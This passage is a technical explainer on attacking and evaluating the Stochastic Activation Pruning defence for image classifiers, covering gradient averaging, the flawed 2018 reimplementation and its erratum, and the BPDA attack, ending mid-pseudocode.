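Dhillon and colleagues compared SAP with simpler random methods on the same CIFAR-10 task. Dropout gave little robustness in any form. When applied at a low rate to the already trained network, it matched the undefended model's accuracy under small perturbations and lost accuracy quickly under larger ones. Networks trained with dropout were about as vulnerable as the undefended model, whether or not dropout stayed on during the attack.

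They tested four forms of Gaussian noise, either adding a random number to each weight or activation or multiplying it by a random factor with a mean of 1. None of these networks gained any notable robustness. Adding more noise to the weights only lowered accuracy under attack. With noise added to the activations, accuracy dropped quickly as either the noise or the budget grew.

Random weight pruning with SAP's formula came closest to SAP's pattern. Some settings did marginally better than the undefended model at small budgets and worse at larger ones, but Dhillon and colleagues saw no clear robustness at any setting.

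Dhillon and colleagues attacked each random method using its own averaged gradients. These attacks mostly worked, so randomness alone is not enough to stop gradient averaging. SAP may have scored better because it reduced the number of images that fool the network, or because its gradients varied more from run to run than those of the other methods, so that averaging 100 of them was not enough. A transfer attack on every method would have helped to distinguish these explanations, because it does not depend on noisy gradients. If SAP had lost its advantage under that attack, noise would have been the likelier explanation. Dhillon and colleagues report transfer results only for SAP.

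### SAP on an adversarially trained network

To test SAP on top of adversarial training, Dhillon and colleagues trained another ResNet-20 on a mixture of 80% ordinary images and 20% adversarial examples with λ = 2. They generated these examples using the network from one pass through the data earlier. The trained network's accuracy was 75.0% on unaltered images, and 72.9%, 70.9% and 67.5% under one-step attacks at λ = 1, 2 and 4.

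This network loses far more accuracy on unaltered images than SAP does, but its accuracy falls more slowly as the perturbation grows. Under one-step attacks, SAP alone was 5.6 points more accurate than this network at λ = 1 and 1.8 points more accurate at λ = 2.

Adding SAP to the adversarially trained network slightly lowered its accuracy on unaltered images, to 74.1%, and made little difference against attacks with small budgets. At λ = 16 and λ = 32, it raised accuracy under attack by 7.8 and 7.9 points. Dhillon and colleagues concluded that the benefits of SAP and adversarial training add up.

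SAP helped the ordinary network at small budgets but harmed it at λ = 16. On the adversarially trained network, it did almost nothing at small budgets and helped at λ = 16. These results fit poorly with the conclusion that the benefits of SAP and adversarial training add up, because the gains would then appear at the same budgets on both networks.

The gains at λ = 16 and 32 were also measured against one-step attacks, which are a poor test at such large budgets because a single step goes far beyond the region where the gradient approximates the loss well. Dhillon and colleagues did not report an iterative or transfer attack on the combined defence, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain under either.

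They also checked calibration. A well-calibrated classifier is right on about 80% of the images it labels with 80% confidence. The undefended model was poorly calibrated at every budget above zero. SAP, the adversarially trained network and the combination of the two were close to ideal up to λ = 4, and the combination came closest at larger budgets.

Good calibration would be useful under attack, since a user could at least distrust the classifier's low-confidence answers. But the calibration measurements used the same direct attacks as the accuracy figures. If those attacks can't find the images that fool SAP, the measurements can't show how confident SAP is when it gets those images wrong.

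### Atari games

Dhillon and colleagues also tested SAP on networks that play Atari video games. Each network receives the last four greyscale frames and estimates how many points each action will eventually bring. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. An attacker can change the frames slightly so that a bad action gets the highest estimate. Dhillon and colleagues added SAP after the agents had trained for 100 million steps per game, again using r = m.

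Scores in different games have different units, so the results are percentage changes relative to the same agent without SAP, at the same budget.

| Game | No attack | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | −12.2% | +10.4% |
| Asterix | −33.4% | +13.3% |
| Bank Heist | −59.2% | +131.7% |
| Battle Zone | −65.8% | −22.0% |
| Beam Rider | −15.8% | +164.5% |
| Bowling | −4.5% | +3,425.9% |

Without an attack, SAP lowered the score in all six games. The agent lost about two thirds of its points in Battle Zone and more than half in Bank Heist. These losses were much heavier than the 6.5-point drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. Pruning may have done more damage here because an agent makes a long series of decisions, and one mistake can spoil what follows. Under attack, SAP raised the score in every reported case except Battle Zone at λ = 1.

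The large percentages are easy to misread because they compare SAP with the unprotected agent under attack and do not measure how much of its own normal score the agent with SAP kept. In Bowling, SAP's score at λ = 1 was about 35 times the unprotected agent's. Unless the attack improved SAP's play, the unprotected agent must have fallen below 3% of its normal score, and even a poor score could be many times higher than that. The Atari tests also did not include a transfer attack, the test that had exposed the weakness of the direct attack on CIFAR-10.

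### What had they tested by the time of the critique?

Athalye and colleagues described these experiments differently. In the first version of their critique, dated 1 February 2018, they wrote that SAP's designers had tested it only with attacks that take a single step along the gradient. They added that a gradient computed from one sample of the randomness is ineffective against a random defence, which suggests they thought the SAP paper had used such gradients.

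Neither point applies to the paper that Dhillon and colleagues posted in March 2018, which includes the iterative attack with ten gradients per step and one-step attacks that average 100 gradients. Athalye and colleagues must have worked from an earlier version, because their critique came out a month before and covered papers accepted for ICLR 2018, the machine-learning conference where SAP appeared.

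Dhillon and colleagues may have added the iterative test later, in which case Athalye and colleagues' remark about single steps was correct when they wrote it. The test comes last among the experiments, and none of the comparisons with other defences uses it, which is consistent with a late addition but does not prove one. Gradient averaging is less likely to have been added late, because the paper derives it along with the defence and uses it in nearly all the experiments. It is still unclear whether the version that Athalye and colleagues read included gradient averaging.

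The two groups' iterative attacks were more alike than the critique suggests, since Athalye and colleagues also averaged ten gradients per step. Yet they reported 9% accuracy at ε = 0.015, while Dhillon and colleagues had measured 76.7% at almost the same budget. Averaging therefore cannot explain the difference. Athalye and colleagues ran a stronger iterative search, but the copy of SAP they attacked also turned out to be weakened.

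## Why should averaging gradients defeat a random defence?

Researchers first used gradient averaging to fool classifiers through a camera. An adversarial image often stops working once someone prints and photographs it, because distance, angle and lighting change what the classifier receives. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) chose a distribution of such changes, then searched for one image that fools the classifier on average across them. They called the method Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

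"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each altered to make a classifier output a randomly chosen target class. Under random rotation, rescaling, noise and changes of brightness, the classifier output the target class 96.4% of the time. The paper also describes a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice.

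Someone attacking a random defence has the same task, except that the variation comes from the classifier instead of the camera. Athalye and colleagues adopted EOT for this in 2018.

### The gradient of an average

Let t stand for one outcome of the defence's random draws, and f(t(x)) for the loss on image x with that outcome. The attacker can't know which outcome will occur, so the sensible goal is to raise the expected loss, E[f(t(x))], which is the mean over all outcomes. This requires its gradient, and

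∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

The attacker needs the gradient of the expected loss, which equals the mean of the gradients from individual runs because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The attacker can estimate this mean with a private copy of the defence. For example, if there are only two outcomes, t₁ with probability 0.7 and t₂ with probability 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 f(t₁(x)) + 0.3 f(t₂(x)), so its gradient is 0.7 ∇f(t₁(x)) + 0.3 ∇f(t₂(x)).

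This calculation treats 0.7 and 0.3 as constants, so the identity holds only if the distribution of t does not depend on x. Otherwise it can fail. Suppose x is a single number between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is x, which has a gradient of 1. But the loss on any one run is a constant with zero gradient, so averaging the gradients over any number of runs gives zero.

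Camera angles meet the condition because they don't depend on the pattern on the turtle. SAP computes its probabilities from the activations, which depend on the image, so it does not meet the condition. A later section covers the consequences.

One step of PGD with gradient averaging works as follows:

1. Run the defence k times on the current image, with fresh random draws each time.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each run.
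3. Take the mean of the k gradients.
4. Take the usual PGD step, using the sign of the mean.

### How noise hides the direction

Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of k independent draws then has a standard deviation of 1/√k. Its sign is correct with probability Φ(0.1√k), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

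| Draws k | Standard deviation of the mean | Probability of the right sign | Share of the possible rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.999 | 99.8% |

The last column is for a one-step attack on a linear loss where every pixel value has a gradient of this size and noise. Each pixel value moved the wrong way cancels one moved the right way, so an attack using a single draw raises the loss by only 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08 of what an exact gradient would achieve. A classifier with no real robustness could easily withstand such a weak attack.

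Averaging gradients works better than repeating the whole attack with single random draws, because each repeated attempt is about equally weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) recommend averaging n gradients rather than averaging the results of n failed attacks.

Reducing the noise by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many draws. How soon extra draws stop helping depends on the defence and the perturbation budget ε. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used ten draws because more brought no significant gain. *DRIFT* (2025) tested another random defence with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by about one point at ε = 1/255 but by 6.3 points at 8/255, so ten draws were evidently too few at the larger budget.

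### Why small steps help

An iterative attack makes fresh draws at every step, so it also averages over steps. Suppose the attacker uses one draw per step, and each step moves the same pixel value in the right direction 54% of the time. If each step is a quarter of the budget, the value moves back and forth and ends up, on average, only about 26% of the way to the edge the attacker wants. If each step is one fortieth of the budget, a mistake moves the value only slightly the wrong way. After a couple of thousand of these smaller steps, the value is on average about 86% of the way there, provided that the mean gradient stays the same.

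A standard result on noisy optimisation leads to the same conclusion. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, apply it to attacks. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after T steps is of the order of

1/T + σ/√T

where σ measures the noise in each gradient. Averaging k draws per step divides σ by √k, which turns the second term into σ/√(kT). That term depends only on the total number of gradients, kT, however the attacker divides them between draws and steps. The first term shrinks only with more steps. Neural networks don't give convex problems, so the formula is only a guide, but it suggests spending a fixed number of gradients on many steps with few draws each.

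Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested this on a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees. The attack fooled the classifier on every image, both with ten steps of five draws each and with 50 steps of one draw each. They also repeated published attacks on five defences with a single draw per step, in some cases with more or smaller steps. Each attack still succeeded on at least 96% of images. One of the five defences was SAP, but they used the faulty 2018 version, so that result is not evidence about the real defence.

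By contrast, the iterative attack in the SAP paper took steps that were too few and too large for errors to average out this way.

### Averaging losses or averaging outputs

EOT averages the loss over runs. If the defence averages its outputs over runs before picking a class, the attacker could also compute the loss of the mean output. With cross-entropy, the two losses differ. Suppose one run gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01. The mean loss is about 2.4, nearly all of it from the second run, which the attacker has already fooled. The mean probability is 0.455, which gives a loss of about 0.8.

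The choice of attack can matter greatly. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a defence that applies random changes to each image before classifying it. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the defence had 89.0% accuracy on unaltered images. EOT with ten draws per step lowered accuracy only to 70.8%, while their own attack lowered it to 6.3%.

Their attack averaged the network's raw class scores (logits) and maximised the gap between the best wrong class and the true class. It also gave more weight to the parts of the gradient that transfer best between networks, and used momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step and so averages gradients across steps. Without momentum, accuracy was 51%. Momentum alone, with the original loss, reduced accuracy to 23%. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the stronger attacks had less variable gradients. The 70.8% was therefore largely due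 to noise, even though that attack already used averaging. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, 33.8% against 29.9%.

### When a random prediction withstands a random attack

Even a perfect average is only the best direction across all draws, and the classifier will make new draws when it sees the altered image. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out when the new prediction survives. The attacker computes a perturbation δ from one set of draws, and the defender averages the outputs from another set. Let f_y and f_c be the defender's mean scores for the true class y and a wrong class c. If the scores are linear in the image, the prediction stays correct exactly when, for every wrong class,

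(f_y − f_c) / (‖∇(f_y − f_c)‖ · cos α) > ‖δ‖

The double bars mean Euclidean length, not the largest change to any pixel. The numerator is the margin by which the true class leads class c. The length of the margin's gradient is the rate at which the margin falls in the direction where it falls fastest, and α is the angle between that direction and the attacker's perturbation. If α is 90 degrees or more, the perturbation doesn't reduce the margin, so it won't make the classifier choose class c.

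Suppose the margin is 0.6 and its gradient has length 0.5. A perturbation in the worst direction needs a length of 1.2 to change the label. A perturbation at an angle α to that direction, with cos α = 0.25, needs a length of 4.8.

For curved scores, Däubener and Fischer add (L/2)‖δ‖ to the denominator, where L is an upper bound on how quickly the gradient can change. If this stricter condition holds, the attack is guaranteed to fail, but an attack may also fail when it doesn't hold. In their tests, the condition was too strict to be informative except for very small perturbations. The linear condition matched the measured accuracy well when perturbations were small.

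The attacker can't change the margin or its gradient, but can reduce the angle by taking more draws. Däubener and Fischer conjecture, with support from simulations, that the expected angle grows with the variance of the gradients and shrinks as the mean gradient gets longer. For example, suppose an image has 3,072 values whose gradients all have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the defender averages 100 runs. The angle is about 86 degrees if the attacker uses one draw and 60 degrees with 100 draws. It approaches 45 degrees, not zero, as the number of draws grows, because the defender's gradient is still noisy.

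Däubener and Fischer conclude that extra draws can reduce the effect of randomness but never remove it. However, the remaining 45-degree angle to a perfect attack gives the defender no extra protection on average. If the defender used one run instead of 100, the angle would grow to 84 degrees, but the defender's gradient would be about seven times longer. These effects cancel, so the margin would fall at the same average rate. Following the exact mean gradient gives the highest average rate an attacker can achieve without knowing the draws.

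Experiments by Däubener and Fischer support this. They trained several kinds of random network on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and on CIFAR-10. Using more draws in the attack lowered every network's accuracy, including under PGD with 100 steps, although some networks changed little beyond a few draws. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they added random weights to the last layer of an adversarially trained network. Increasing the number of draws from one to ten lowered its accuracy under attack from 48.0% to 43.9% and raised the average cosine from 0.20 to 0.27.

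The number of runs used for each prediction made hardly any difference. A CIFAR-10 network with 30% dropout kept 42.6% accuracy under attack with one run and 42.8% with 100. With 60% dropout, which makes the predictions more variable, accuracy was 47.0% with 100 runs. Dropout's random choices, unlike SAP's, don't depend on the image.

The number of prediction runs barely changes the average, but it affects how reliable a measurement is. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) found that scoring a random defence on a single run gives highly variable estimates of its robustness.

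Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, studied a defence with far more randomness. It adds noise to each image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, before classification. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD and 59.3% with gradient averaging. When they used the same fixed random draws for the attack and the test, accuracy was 23.7%. Perturbations computed for two different sets of draws had a correlation of only 0.08, and averaging raised the correlation with the best attack on a given set to just 0.17.

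Yuezhang and Wei therefore describe gradient averaging as a transfer attack from the average classifier to the one drawn at random. They attribute the accuracy lost when the draws are fixed to gradient masking. This claim is too strong, because fixing the draws gives the attacker information that isn't available in the white-box setting. The difference between 59.3% and 23.7% may be due partly to the matching penny gap, which is a real advantage of randomness, and partly to a weak attack. The experiment can't separate the two.

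### What averaging cannot repair

Averaging reduces noise but not bias. Suppose an error in the attacker's method shifts the mean gradient in the earlier example from 0.1 to −0.2. One draw then gives the right sign with probability 0.42, but the average of 100 draws does so with probability only 0.02, so using more draws makes the attacker more likely to move in the wrong direction.

Sitawarin and colleagues measured the effect on BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of image changes. Its designers had attacked it with BPDA, using small neural networks to approximate the gradients of the changes. On a version with only differentiable changes, attacks that averaged over draws left accuracy at 65.3% when they used these approximations and 26.1% when they used exact gradients. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes introducing bias on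 purpose, by consistently shifting the direction an attacker infers from the classifier's scores. Averaging repeated queries does not remove that shift.

Averaging doesn't fix numerical failures either. A very confident network may give the true class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, which makes the gradient zero. If this happens on every run, the mean is also zero. A single undefined value among the k gradients makes the mean undefined. Computing the loss from the logits can avoid the rounding, and it strengthened the attack on one of Däubener and Fischer's networks.

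Finally, even the exact expected gradient may be little help to the attacker. In the earlier example, where boundaries touch a circle from all sides, the directions towards them cancel out. The mean gradient is zero because no single perturbation fools most of the classifiers, so the defence really is robust. But the mean gradient can also be useless at the current image when adversarial examples do exist nearby, for instance where the expected loss is flat or has many small bumps.

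Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, found bumps in the loss landscapes of several random defences. Averaging gradients over more random draws at one image improves the estimate of the slope there, but gives no information about the slope nearby. They therefore also averaged gradients over slightly shifted copies of the image. Against a network with learned random noise in its layers, PGD left 50.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Using 16 draws lowered this only to 49.1%, and 16 shifted copies to 48.7%, but using both lowered it to 34.8%. The combined attack computed 256 gradients per step, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. However, neither 32 draws alone nor 32 shifted copies alone matched the combination.

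## What did the 2018 attack find, and what was wrong with it?

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported that gradient averaging cut SAP's accuracy to zero. They attacked their own implementation of SAP, which lacked part of the defence. Their figures are correct for that implementation but do not apply to SAP as its designers described it.

### The attack and its results

Athalye and colleagues had to write their own version of SAP because its complete code was not public at the time. They built it on a wide ResNet, a larger network than the ResNet-20 in the SAP paper. The wide ResNet classified 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The team ran untargeted PGD on the whole test set. Their attacks generally used 100 to 10,000 steps, depending on how long they took to converge.

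At each step they ran the copy k = 10 times on the current image, with fresh random draws, and moved in the direction of

∇f₁(x) + ∇f₂(x) + … + ∇f₁₀(x)

where fᵢ is the network produced by the i-th set of draws. The sum points the same way as the mean, so this is gradient averaging. Ten draws, they found, gave useful gradients.

Athalye and colleagues also had to fix a numerical problem. SAP divides each surviving activation by its keep probability q, so the gradient contains the factor 1/q, which is very large for weak activations. If the magnitudes of a layer's activations add up to 10 and SAP makes four draws, an activation of 0.0001 has a keep probability of about 0.00004. When it does survive, the factor is about 25,000, and that one term can outweigh the rest of the gradient. For an activation of exactly zero, the formula divides zero by zero. They either capped the size of the gradients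 or rewrote the calculation in a numerically stable form.

With both measures in place, accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031.

Accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10% under their stricter test, which counted an attack as successful only if the copy misclassified the image on all ten random runs. A perturbation has a 90% chance of passing this test only if it fools the copy on about 99% of runs. So for most images, one perturbation worked on nearly every pruned variant of the copy. The matching penny gap, the only real advantage that secret draws could give, must therefore have been very small.

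### SAP among nine defences

SAP was one of the nine defences in papers accepted for ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues studied all nine and concluded that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They reported breaking six of those completely and one partly. The other two both used adversarial training, and one of them, the method from Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031.

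Athalye and colleagues used SAP and a defence by Cihang Xie and colleagues as their examples of stochastic gradients. Xie's group enlarged each ImageNet picture by a random amount and padded it with a random border before classifying it. The strongest attack they tried left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack by averaging gradients and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack had to succeed on all ten runs to count.

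That result still holds, so SAP was never the only evidence that averaging can defeat a random defence. Unlike SAP's keep probabilities, however, the random enlargement does not depend on the picture's content.

### The missing step

In 2020, Dhillon and Carlini found the error. The copy of the defence classified each image from a single random run, whereas the real defence averages its predictions over several runs.

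The omission is easy to understand, because someone who programmed the formal algorithm in the SAP paper as printed would have left the averaging out. The algorithm describes one run through the network and returns that run's output. Dhillon and colleagues mention averaging only in one sentence about their experiments, where they write that they computed the output of random models "as an average over multiple forward passes", but they do not say how many.

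The omission led to a second change. With r = m, the recommended number of draws, a single run of SAP is noisy and makes more mistakes on unaltered images than the average of many runs, so the copy was less accurate on those images than it should have been. Either averaging more runs or pruning less could recover the lost accuracy. The copy pruned less, using r = 2m, twice the recommended number of draws. This raised its accuracy on unaltered images to about 83%, close to the 83.3% in the SAP paper.

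The copy and the real defence were about equally accurate on ordinary images, but for different reasons. The real defence pruned heavily on every run and averaged away much of the resulting noise. The copy had less noise to begin with because it was closer to the undefended model.

### How much doubling the draws matters

The four-activation layer from the earlier example, with values 4, 3, 2 and 1, gives an idea of the size of the change. An activation h comes out as h/q with probability q and as zero otherwise. The mean of its square is q · (h/q)² = h²/q, and its mean is h, so its variance is

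h²/q − h² = h²(1 − q)/q

Here r = m means four draws, and r = 2m means eight.

| Activation h | Keep probability, r = 4 | Keep probability, r = 8 | Variance, r = 4 | Variance, r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 9.9 | 2.4 |

Doubling the number of draws removes about three quarters of the variance. The variance of the largest activation, which usually matters most to the next layer, falls by nearly nine tenths. All four activations survive in 41% of runs, up from 6%.

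The effect can be even larger in a real layer. Suppose half the activations in a big layer are zero, as often happens after a ReLU, and the other half are all the same size. SAP then draws only from the active half. With r = m, it prunes about 14% of the active values on each run. Raising r to 2m lowers that to about 2% and cuts the variance to roughly an eighth. Layers with very unequal activations behave differently, but in every case the copy was a milder form of SAP.

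This noise affects the attacker more than the defender, who averages 100 outputs. That would cut the variance of 9.9 to about 0.1 if the rest of the network were linear, so the real defence gives steadier answers than the copy even though each of its runs is noisier. The attacker averages only ten gradients. If the noise in the gradient grew in proportion to the noise in the example layer, the attacker would need about 40 draws on the real defence to match the precision of ten on the copy. This rough estimate is probably too low for a deep network, where the noise from one pruned layer passes into the next and changes what that layer prunes.

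### A difference that did not matter

The copy also differed from SAP in how it chose which activations to keep. SAP draws activations with replacement, which is multinomial sampling. The copy instead kept each activation independently with probability q. Dhillon and Carlini call this binomial sampling and concluded that it did not cause the problem.

Each activation, taken on its own, has the same survival probability q and the same scaling factor under both schemes, so its mean and variance are the same. Every figure in the table above holds for both.

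The schemes differ only in how the activations vary together. Multinomial sampling uses a fixed number of draws, so the survival of one activation makes the survival of another slightly less likely. The effect is noticeable in a layer of four. With four draws, all four activations survive in 6% of runs under multinomial sampling and in 13% under independent coin tosses. Independent tosses also remove the whole layer in just under 1% of runs, which cannot happen in SAP.

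In a large layer, whether one activation survives has almost no effect on whether another does. With 10,000 activations of equal size and r = m, the correlation between the survival of any two is about −0.00006 under multinomial sampling. Across the whole layer, these small correlations make the number of survivors vary less. About 6,320 activations survive on average under both schemes, but that number typically varies by 31 from run to run under multinomial sampling and by 48 with independent coin flips. The copy is therefore slightly noisier than SAP, and extra noise cannot explain why it was easier to attack.

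### The attack on the corrected defence

Dhillon and Carlini restored r = m, averaged 100 runs for each prediction and tried gradient averaging again. The attack no longer worked. Its targeted success rate stayed below 50% even after 10,000 iterations.

This is a targeted success rate, so accuracy could have been well below 50%, and the figure cannot be compared directly with the 0% from 2018. Even so, a working targeted attack should succeed on nearly every image at this budget if it has thousands of steps, and this one stopped improving before it did.

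Noise is unlikely to be the whole reason, because random errors should mostly cancel over 10,000 steps. A consistent error in the gradients would not cancel, and SAP could have one because its pruning probabilities depend on the image. Dhillon and Carlini broke the corrected defence with a different method, which leaves the pruning out of the gradient computation and reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

The 2018 count of six completely broken defences is therefore still correct and still includes SAP, even though the original attack on SAP does not work.

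### Where the faulty copy went next

Other researchers had meanwhile accepted the 2018 result as reported. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a long review of attacks and defences, described SAP as relying on gradient masking and as vulnerable to an iterative attack with gradients computed over several random runs. The diagnosis of masking was fair, but the attack the review cited as proof fails on the real defence.

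The code travelled too. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, tested a new black-box attack on 13 defences and took their SAP model from the 2018 code. Their attack uses no gradients from the network. It keeps a probability distribution over perturbations, centred on a current best guess, and improves the guess in rounds:

1. Draw 300 random perturbations around the current guess and clip each to the budget.
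2. Run the network on each altered image and record how far the true class leads the best wrong class.
3. Move the guess towards the perturbations that reduced the lead most.
4. Repeat for up to 600 rounds, or until one of the sampled images fools the network.

This kind of attack works fairly well against a random defence. The defence makes a different set of random draws for each of the 300 images, so one round already averages over many versions of the defence.

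At ε = 0.031, it fooled the SAP copy on 100% of the images that the copy had originally classified correctly. The same table gives 100% for the white-box attack from 2018. That column is headed BPDA for every defence, but the 2018 paper describes gradient averaging for SAP, so this is a different attack from the BPDA attack that broke the real defence two years later.

Li and colleagues also ran two older attacks that work from the network's outputs alone, with very different results.

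| Attack | Success on the SAP copy | Success on an undefended wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| NATTACK | 100% | 100% |
| QL, which estimates gradients from random samples around the image | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| ZOO, which estimates gradients from tiny changes to the image | 5.9% | 99.3% |

ZOO probably failed because of noise. It estimates a slope from the difference between the network's outputs on two almost identical images. When the network changes at random between the two runs, most of that difference comes from the randomness. Someone who had tried only ZOO would have thought the copy extremely robust. QL spreads its samples more widely and was hardly affected. Li and colleagues turned QL into their own attack one change at a time, and the success rate on the copy rose from 96.2% to 97.7%, 98.9% and finally 100%.

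The randomness slowed their attack. Success on the copy rose much more gradually from round to round than on the undefended network, and they suggested that SAP would have an advantage against an attacker with limited time or queries. Even so, finding an adversarial example took 29.4 seconds on average, a little less than the 33.3 seconds for the white-box attack from 2018.

None of these figures can be applied to the real defence, and it is hard to say whether they would rise or fall. Each run of real SAP is more heavily pruned than a run of the copy, which should hinder an attacker. But an attacker who works from outputs sees the mean of many runs, which is much steadier than the output of a single run. ZOO might therefore do better against real SAP than against the copy, though the defender would need 100 runs to answer each query.

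It is also unclear which model Li and colleagues attacked. They list its accuracy on unaltered images as 93.3%, whereas Dhillon and Carlini put the copy's at about 83%. The 2018 paper suggests about 90%, since it gives 95% for the network without pruning and says r was set so that accuracy dropped by only 5%. Li and colleagues give 92.3% for the wide ResNet underlying SAP, so by their numbers pruning would have made the network more accurate, though they may have measured the two on different trained networks. If the model they attacked did reach 93.3%, it was probably pruned very lightly and was an even poorer stand-in for SAP.

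Reuse of the faulty version did not end with the erratum, since Gao and colleagues were still attacking it in 2022.

### How the error surfaced

Athalye and colleagues prepared a slide headed "Did we get it right?" for their 2018 conference talk. On it, they gave two reasons for confidence. They had reproduced each defence's original results against the weaker attacks its designers had used, and they had shown their own results to those designers. They acknowledged that they might still have made mistakes, and pointed to their public code.

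Neither of the two checks caught the problem with SAP. Reproducing robustness against a weak attack is an easy test for a copy to pass, because many kinds of noise will stop an attack that uses too few gradients. The designers could not tell from a figure of 0% that it came from a different setting of r.

Comparing the copy's public code with the original defence revealed both changes, though only after more than two years. The 2018 paper gives no value for r, and its description of SAP does not mention averaging, so someone reading only the paper could at most have noticed that something was missing. In the erratum, Carlini accepted sole responsibility for the mistake.

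The doubled r should have exposed the bug sooner. The SAP paper reports 83.3% accuracy with r = m, so a copy that needs r = 2m to reach the same accuracy is doing something different. The discrepancy looked harmless partly because the copy ran on a larger network, for which another value of r might have seemed reasonable. Athalye and colleagues also understood the designers' advice to be that r should be chosen by its effect on accuracy, so tuning it seemed to follow the instructions. But when researchers tune a setting to match a published result, the tuning can hide a bug, and the match no longer shows that the copy is faithful.

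A later attack on another defence, by a group that again included Carlini, contained a similar mistake. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced it to a loop that restarted PGD up to 20 times. Each restart measured the budget from the previous altered image instead of the original, so a perturbation meant to stay within 8/255 could grow to 160/255. Fort, who had co-designed the defence, became suspicious when a fresh implementation of the attack gave inconsistent results, and found the mistake by reading the attackers' code. The attackers promptly acknowledged it. With the budget enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, where the attackers had reported close to zero, but Fort tested a considerably stronger version of the defence than the attackers had.

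## Which attack broke the correctly implemented defence, and why did it work?

The direct attack on the corrected defence did not reach 50% targeted success, so Dhillon and Carlini made targeted adversarial examples on the undefended model, without pruning. SAP assigned 70% of these examples to the attacker's chosen class.

An attacker who never ran the defence therefore did better than one who differentiated through it thousands of times, which suggested gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their own, weaker transfer test. If both later attacks used the same images and target classes, then on more than 20% of the images the transferred example worked and the direct attack failed.

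The transfer result also meant that SAP's accuracy could be at most 30%. Making a second classifier choose one particular wrong class is harder than just making it err, so a 70% success rate suggests that SAP and the undefended model have largely the same weaknesses, as one would expect since they share every weight.

But a transfer attack alters the image using the undefended model, without checking whether the result still fools the network after pruning. To fool the network on the remaining images, Dhillon and Carlini needed an attack that used derivatives as clean as the undefended model's but still responded to SAP's actual output. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) does both.

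### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA for defences that contain an operation with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth and then classifies the result. Both 0.63 and 0.631 become 0.6, so the derivative of the rounding step is zero. Backpropagation multiplies by that derivative, so the whole gradient becomes zero.

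Rounding hardly changes the image, however. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier, g(x) is close to x, so the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The forward pass still rounds the pixels, but the backward pass treats rounding as if it did nothing. If the loss rises with a pixel value, repeatedly increasing that value will eventually move it to the next rounding level. A single step may be too small to change the rounded value, which is one reason BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

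The general version replaces any layer that lacks a useful derivative with a similar function that has one, again only on the backward pass. Using the substitute on both passes means attacking a different network. Athalye and colleagues found that doing so was many times less effective against thermometer encoding, and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up each image with a generative model. With the real defence in the forward pass, BPDA cut PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

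When the substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, the method is the same as the straight-through estimator, proposed in 2013 for training networks with random neurons.

An attack on SAP does not obviously need BPDA, because a pruned network is differentiable once the random draws are fixed. But Athalye and colleagues noted in a footnote to their 2018 paper that BPDA can also give a more useful gradient on networks that are already differentiable. Two years later, this idea broke the correctly implemented SAP.

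### Pruning forwards but not backwards

Dhillon and Carlini kept the pruning in the forward pass and removed it from the backward pass. For a plain chain of layers, one untargeted step looks like this:

```
given: current image x, original image x0, true label y,
       step size α, budget ε

forward pass, with pruning
    v = x
    for each hidden layer i, from first to last:
        a[i] = W[i] · v
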